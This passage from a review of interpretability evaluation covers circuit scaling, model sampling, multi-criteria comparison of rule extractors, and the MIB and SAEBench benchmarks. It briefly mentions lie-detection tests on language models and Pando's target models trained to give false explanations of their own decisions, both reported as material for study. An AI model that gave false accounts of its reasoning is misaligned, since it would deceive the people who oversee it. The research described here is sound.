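From Pythia-1.4B to Llama-70B, the number of parameters grows by a factor of 50, the running time by 22.5 and the number of connections by 4.8. On a log-log scale, the slopes are about 0.8 for time and 0.4 for connections, which supports the paper's conclusion that circuits grow more slowly than models. But the preserved share of the behavior falls from 0.91 to 0.82. Keeping it at 0.91 would probably take more connections and more time, so the true slopes at constant fidelity may be steeper. The models also come from different families, and one figure per model is not enough to estimate the uncertainty.

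The same table shows that an older method, ACDC, ran out of memory on Pythia-1.4B. This is useful information about ACDC's limits that a list of successful runs would have left out.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares models within one family, which removes some of these differences. Its circuits contain 29–32% of the connections in Pythia-70m but only 2.5–3.2% in Pythia-1.4b. However, the smallest model's top prediction is right only 30% to 67% of the time, compared with at least 92.9% for the larger ones, so the behavior being explained also changes. The larger models' circuits are also less exact by one measure, the KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the model's, which rises from about 0.25 to between 0.51 and 0.65.

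Results for one task may not hold for another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) measures circuits in 32 combinations of task and model. In three Qwen3 models of increasing size, the circuit for an agreement task shrinks from 1,054 connections to 205 and then 190, and the circuit for continuing repeated patterns shrinks too. Two other tasks do not follow this pattern. Across all 32 combinations, circuit size correlates weakly with model size (rank correlation −0.24, p = 0.18). The method trains each model further to concentrate the behavior in fewer connections, so these are not circuits of the original models.

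Researchers also need to use the same definition of a circuit throughout when they compare circuit sizes. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), a transformer predicts the next step of artificial proofs whose rules stay the same while their surface form varies. The extracted circuits still differ depending on whether researchers report a compact circuit that preserves the prediction, a broader graph with supporting connections, or a circuit with a set limit on lost performance.

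A method can finish on large networks but produce unreadable explanations. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares methods that use logical formulas to explain a network's decisions, including on networks with 200 units in every hidden layer. Only some methods finished on all network sizes. VeriX failed in most of the image tasks but did well on medical data, so the kind of task mattered as well as network size. VeriX's explanations were a few kilobytes each, whereas those from the paper's own method were up to hundreds of megabytes.

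### Sampling a population of models

A direct test of generality starts by defining the population of models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that interpretability researchers study particular models but usually want to draw conclusions about models in general. He identifies a model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and asks what would count as a representative sample of language models, a question that has no clear answer yet.

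A claim about a narrow set of models can at least be precise. Trott measures how strongly attention heads attend to the preceding token in 36 Pythia models, with nine random starting points at each of four sizes. Heads that do this selectively tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps at every size. A single curve fitted to all the models accounts for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score over training. The heads' positions in the network varied considerably more. These results support a conclusion about when such heads appear in Pythia models of these sizes, but not in other model families.

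Trott tests a finding about models, but a researcher could test an extraction method in much the same way:

1. Define the population, for example all networks in a public library that take tables of features as input.
2. Draw a random sample of, say, 60 networks.
3. Before extracting anything, fix the method's settings and the conditions for success. These might be at least 90% fidelity on held-out cases, at most 50 feature references and at most one day of computing.
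4. Run the method on every network in the sample and report every failure, including runs that do not finish.

If the method fails on 6 of the 60 networks, the estimated failure rate is 10%, and the true rate is below about 19% with 95% confidence. The networks it fails on may also have something in common, such as many continuous features, which would suggest what to improve.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) comes close to this design, although it studies audits rather than extraction. It uses 1,650 small classifiers to test how well an auditor can estimate a fairness gap from 4 to 100 queries, and it scores the estimates on classifiers not used to develop the auditing tool. If a method never failed on a sample of 1,650, its failure rate would be below about 0.2% at 95% confidence. But all the classifiers have the same layers and only 865 weights and biases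 each, so even a very precise result would apply to just one small architecture.

In its lie-detection tests on four large language models, the same study scores the detectors on new statements and new kinds of lie, not on new models. Studies of large models usually have many test cases but few models. Success on four randomly chosen models would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 53% across models.

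*Pando* (2026) is closer to rule extraction because it builds target models that follow known decision trees. Some models learn to explain their decisions faithfully, some to give false explanations and some to give none. The study scores interpretability methods by how much they improve predictions of a model's behavior on new cases, compared with methods that only query the model. Every model is known to have a short description, so a low score suggests a weakness in the method. With an ordinary network, a low score could also mean that no short description exists. However, models built around a decision tree may be unusually easy to describe with one.

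Models built for real use avoid this problem, but samples of them are small. *Position* (2026), which argues against anecdotal evaluation in genomics, applies five interpretability methods to each of three DNA models with different architectures. This design can help distinguish a weak method from a model that is hard to explain with any of the five. The study uses about 11,500 test sequences and compares the explanations with a database of known binding sites, so it can measure performance on each model quite precisely. But it covers only three models, so even a method that succeeded on all of them could fail on up to 63% of other DNA models.

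## Comparing several methods on several criteria at once

People who choose between extraction methods usually find that each method is best at something. Suppose four methods return these descriptions of the same network:

| Method | Fidelity | Feature references |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 40 |
| B | 0.90 | 10 |
| C | 0.92 | 28 |
| D | 0.89 | 20 |

There are three common ways to combine the two columns, and they can lead to different choices.

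### Eliminating, ranking and weighting

The most cautious way to compare the methods is to drop one only if another does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. This rules out only D here, because B has higher fidelity and fewer references. The remaining methods form a frontier among those compared, which may fall short of the best possible frontier described in the section on trade-offs.

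Eliminating any method that another beats on every criterion requires no judgment about which criterion matters more, but it becomes less useful as criteria are added. If rankings on different criteria were unrelated, a given method would beat another on both of two criteria a quarter of the time, but on all of eight criteria only once in 256.

A second way is to rank the criteria and use each one only to break ties on those before it. If fidelity comes first, A wins, and it would still win with a thousand references. If size comes first, any method that returns a constant answer wins, because a constant answer needs no references.

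Treating small differences in fidelity as ties can make a ranking circular. Suppose size decides between methods whose fidelities are within 0.03 of each other, and three methods have fidelities of 0.96, 0.94 and 0.92 with 40, 25 and 10 references. The second beats the first on size and the third beats the second on size, but the first beats the third on fidelity. Choosing the smallest method that meets a fixed minimum fidelity avoids the circle. With a minimum of 0.90, that is the third method, and with a minimum of 0.95, only the first qualifies.

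The third way is to add up weighted scores, for instance

score = fidelity − λ × (number of feature references).

The penalty λ is the amount of fidelity a reader would give up to avoid one more reference. A scores 0.96 − 40λ and B scores 0.90 − 10λ, so they tie when 30λ = 0.06, or λ = 0.002. A leads by 0.92 to 0.89 at a penalty of 0.001, and B leads by 0.87 to 0.84 at 0.003. If each fidelity comes from 1,000 separate test cases, the 0.06 difference in fidelity has a margin of error of about 0.023, so the true tie could be from about 0.0012 to 0.0028.

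C never has the highest score, whatever the penalty. It comes closest at a penalty of 0.002, where it scores 0.864 and A and B both score 0.88. But C is the best choice for someone who can read at most 30 references and wants the highest fidelity. A method can therefore be the best choice for some readers even if no penalty gives it the highest weighted score.

Many comparisons avoid choosing λ by rescaling every measure to run from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best, then adding the results. With only A and B, each gets 1 on one measure and 0 on the other, so they tie. Adding a third method with a fidelity of 0.60 and 40 references raises B's rescaled fidelity from 0 to 0.83, so B beats A by 1.83 to 1, although neither description has changed. Adding up ranks has the same weakness and also ignores how large the differences are.

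### Five rule extractors on eight measures

*A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* (Vilone and Longo, 2021, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence) compares five rule extractors on several criteria. Vilone and Longo applied the extractors to networks with two hidden layers for 15 public data sets, which have between 12,330 and 581,012 examples and between 2 and 26 classes.

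Trepan was one of the five methods. C4.5Rule-PANE labels the training data and some random inputs with the network's predictions, then runs C4.5 on them. REFNE uses a similar sample but allows at most three conditions per rule. RxREN and its variant RxNCM take one feature at a time and search for the range of values that corresponds to each class.

Vilone and Longo scored the rule sets on eight measures. Four concern agreement: fidelity, accuracy (which they call correctness), completeness (the share of cases that some rule covers) and robustness (the share of cases whose answer stays the same when a little random noise is added). Two concern size: the number of rules and the average number of conditions per rule. The last two are the share of classes that some rule predicts and the overlap between rules.

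To look for an overall winner, they used the Friedman test, which works on ranks:

1. For one data set, rank the five methods from 1 to 5 on each measure, giving tied methods the average of their ranks.
2. Average each method's ranks over the eight measures. Call the result Rⱼ for method j.
3. Calculate Q = 12b/(k(k + 1)) × Σⱼ (Rⱼ − (k + 1)/2)², where k = 5 is the number of methods and b = 8 the number of measures. Ties require a small correction.

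If no method ranks consistently high or low, every average rank is close to 3 and Q is small. A Q above about 9.5 is significant at the 5% level.

Only one data set, on credit card defaults, passed this threshold (p = 0.033), with REFNE ranked lowest. Fifteen independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 54% of the time. Vilone and Longo conclude that the measures provide too little evidence to call any method superior. They also report a pooled test over all the data sets with Q = −1414. This must be an error, because Q is a sum of squares and cannot be negative.

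### Why the test found no winner

The methods were far from equal. Summarizing the scores that Vilone and Longo list for each data set gives:

| Method | Average fidelity | Median number of rules | Median conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5Rule-PANE | 0.87 | 2,885 | 15.2 |
| Trepan | 0.70 | 3 | 4.6 |
| RxREN | 0.46 | 1 | 1.0 |
| RxNCM | 0.41 | 2 | 1.0 |
| REFNE | 0.39 | 8,467 | 2.0 |

C4.5Rule-PANE had the highest fidelity on all 15 data sets. A Friedman test on fidelity alone, with the data sets as the repetitions, gives a Q of about 42 and a p-value near 10⁻⁸, so the methods differ very clearly in fidelity. But C4.5Rule-PANE also had the most conditions in total on 13 of the data sets. On one of these, which covers forest cover types, it produced 150,534 rules with about 3.1 million conditions.

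The test treats the eight measures as repetitions of one experiment, so a method's good ranks on fidelity and bad ranks on size cancel out. Suppose a method came first on six measures and last on the two size measures, and the other four methods had equal average ranks. Its average rank would be 2 and theirs 3.25, which gives Q = 4.0 and p = 0.41, so the test would not detect even a lead that large. The test also assumes that the repetitions are independent, but fidelity and accuracy were strongly correlated in these results.

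Some of the scores also need checking. On the chess data, REFNE returned no rules. Its empty rule set gets the best possible scores for number of rules, rule length, overlap and robustness. Ranking it first or joint first on these four measures reproduces the published statistic for chess, 3.090, so the analysis evidently counted the empty rule set as a good result. On letter recognition, RxREN returned a single rule that gives the same letter for every image. It ranks first on size but agrees with the network only 4.3% of the time.

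Eliminating any method that another beats on fidelity and number of rules is more informative here. This eliminates REFNE on all 14 data sets where it returned any rules. Trepan remains on 12 of the 15 data sets, and C4.5Rule-PANE on all 15. Someone who needs a readable rule set would look at Trepan first, and someone who needs the highest fidelity and will never read the whole rule set would look at C4.5Rule-PANE.

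The lack of a winner is therefore mainly due to the test, which requires a method to be good at everything. The ranking also depends partly on settings. To save time, Vilone and Longo limited Trepan's trees to a size of 15, about half of Craven's limit. A tree with 15 two-way tests has only 16 leaves, too few for each of the 26 letters in the letter data set to have its own, and Trepan's fidelity on that data set was 0.15. They also required REFNE's rules to have a fidelity of at least 50% and did no further tuning.

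### Circuits and concepts in language models

Comparisons of methods for language models involve the same conflict between fidelity and size. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods on four transformers with between 117 million and 8 billion parameters. The tasks are supplying a missing name, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions.

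One half of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits. Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upward, and a removal test measures how much of the behavior each circuit preserves. Let f(k) be that share for the circuit with a fraction k of the connections. Mueller and colleagues calculate two scores:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, both from k = 0 to k = 1.

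The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well, while the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower for circuits that behave like the model, including its weaknesses. Suppose two methods each supply one circuit with half the model's connections, and the first circuit preserves 140% of the model's score while the second preserves 100%. With linear interpolation between circuit sizes, the first method has the better CPR (0.95 against 0.75) and the second has the better CMD (0.25 against 0.31).

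Averaging over sizes avoids the choice of a single penalty, but it implicitly weights all sizes equally, so the circuits small enough that a person might read them hardly affect the score. Circuits with at most 1% of the connections make up only 1% of the range. A method whose circuits preserve nothing up to that size and everything from 2% onward would have a CMD of 0.015.

EAP-IG-inputs performed best on average. It uses the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, to estimate the effect of replacing each connection's value, and it averages several such estimates. On the name task, its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.04 on all four models, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits.

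Other rankings were less stable. Measuring each connection's effect exactly, by replacing one value at a time, gave the best CMD for GPT-2 small on the name task (0.02) but a poor one for a Qwen model (0.49). Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples because this method is slow. They add that effects measured one at a time may not predict what happens when many connections change together.

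The benchmark also includes a small model trained to contain a known circuit, so the methods' answers can be checked. The score is the probability that a method ranks a connection inside the true circuit above one outside it. A simpler gradient method that replaces values with averages scored 0.78, ahead of EAP-IG-inputs at 0.71. For GPT-2 small on the name task, EAP-IG-inputs did better, with a CMD of 0.03 compared with 0.29 (lower is better). One reason may be that CMD and EAP-IG-inputs both use replacement values from altered inputs, which gives EAP-IG-inputs an advantage.

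The other half of the benchmark tests whether a method can locate a given concept, such as the carried digit in addition. Adding 17 + 25 requires carrying a 1. The researcher runs the model on 30 + 47, which has no carry, and copies the features that supposedly hold the carried digit from that run into the run on 17 + 25. If the method has found the right features, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

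Distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the activations from examples of the concept, did best overall. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's ordinary activation values. For the position of the right answer in multiple-choice questions, the average scores in a Llama model were 77% for alignment search, 66% for ordinary values and 58% for autoencoder features. For the carried digit in a Gemma model, all three scored between 31% and 33%, possibly because the model doesn't add numbers by carrying a digit. The comparison also puts sparse autoencoders at a disadvantage, because their features are learned without information about which concept will be tested.

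A competition later that year used the same benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that combining several circuit methods gave the best CPR, while filtering out connections with inconsistent effects gave the best CMD. They see no clear winner, because the best method depends on the score. It also depends on the model. On the name task, one entry had a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 small and 0.57 for Qwen.

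Competition entries also raised the scores for locating concepts. In Llama, a non-linear version of alignment search located a city's continent 83% of the time on average, up from 75%. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may find features that the model does not contain, so some of the gain may come from the method learning the concept rather than finding it in the model.

### Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

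Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, apply eight measures to more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven types. The criteria in the last column are the closest matches:

| Measure | What it tests | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text with reconstructed activations | Output fidelity |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can use a label to predict a feature's activity | Comprehensibility, mixed with fidelity |
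| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features identify a known concept | Comprehensibility |
| Feature absorption | Whether a general feature fails where a more specific one takes over | Comprehensibility |
| RAVEL | Whether changing features alters one fact about a city and leaves others alone | Internal faithfulness |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of biology and little else | Internal faithfulness |
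| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting features removes an unwanted clue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions | Internal faithfulness, in part |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting one concept's features damages only the classifier for that concept | Internal faithfulness, in part |

Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn features at several levels of detail at once, came first on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. They reconstructed activations less accurately than some of the other methods, so a comparison on fidelity and sparsity alone would have ranked them lower.

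Increasing the autoencoder's size from about 4,000 to 65,000 features generally improved reconstruction and label scores, but for most types of autoencoder it worsened absorption and the removal of spurious correlations. All the autoencoders were trained on the same amount of data, so the larger ones also used more computation.

Rankings partly changed between models. Matryoshka autoencoders were clearly better at removing spurious correlations in Gemma-2-2B, but not in the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because the small model had learned concepts such as professions less well. They do not combine the measures into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary and some measures are much noisier than others.

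The noise was a serious problem. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the tests five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. If s is the standard deviation of the scores, two single runs must differ by about 3.93s before the difference is significant at the 5% level. This threshold is 0.016 for automated interpretability, which is small next to the average score of 0.839. For one version of targeted probe perturbation, it is 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094.

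Chanin also scored autoencoders repeatedly during training. When the tests deleted 500 features at a time, the scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better. He recommends against using either measure. Matryoshka's lead in the 2025 results comes partly from these two measures, so it is less certain. Matryoshka's results on RAVEL and sparse probing are stronger evidence.

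The measures agreed more when the autoencoders differed more. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 for four very different autoencoders but 0.08 for four variants of the Matryoshka type, which the measures ranked almost independently. On several measures, repeating the training with three random seeds produced three different winners. The benchmark can therefore help in choosing between types of autoencoder, but it is much less useful for choosing between close variants, which researchers often need to do.

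*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) concludes that when researchers train target models for a benchmark, how easily those models can be interpreted depends strongly on how they were trained. A ranking of methods on *Pando*, which uses such models, might therefore change with a different training procedure.

### What the comparisons leave out

| Comparison | Comprehensibility | Fidelity | Scalability | Generality |
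|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vilone and Longo | Number and length of rules | Outputs | Not measured | One kind of network |
| Mueller and colleagues | Share of connections in the circuit | Removal tests and copied features | Only which methods were practical to run | Four transformers |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Label scores and tests with known concepts | Outputs and changes to features | Number of features, but not extraction time | Transformers from two families |

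None of the three studies tested descriptions on people or measured how running time grows with the size of the target model, although Mueller and colleagues give the number of model runs that some methods require. Arad and colleagues note that two methods with similar scores may have very different running times, and that a direct comparison would help researchers choose. All the language models were transformers, so the rankings may not hold for other architectures.

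### What to report about a new method

The review *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* lists Craven's four criteria together with accuracy, and warns that they are hard to quantify rigorously. Authors can still give readers enough information to make their own comparison:

- For comprehensibility, they should state the form of the description and at least two counts of its size, such as rules and feature references, with the counting convention. A claim that people understand the descriptions requires a test on readers, with the task, the readers' background and their scores.
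- For fidelity, they should give the agreement on held-out inputs, the source of those inputs, the number of cases and the score of a constant answer. The accuracy of both the model and the description belongs next to it. A claim about the model's internal computation needs a separate test, with the choice of replacement values and the results for random circuits of the same size.
- For scalability, they should report running time, memory and the number of queries at several model sizes, along with the length and fidelity of the description at each size. Runs that did not finish should appear in the results.
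- For generality, they should list what the method requires of a model, which models they tried, how they chose them and where the method failed. They should also mention any changes they made to the method for a particular model.

Results for each model, at several description sizes and with repeated runs, are more useful than a single average because readers can redo the ranking with their own trade-offs. For example, if a ranking assumes that one fewer feature reference is worth a loss of 0.001 in fidelity, a reader who would accept a loss of 0.003 can recalculate it.
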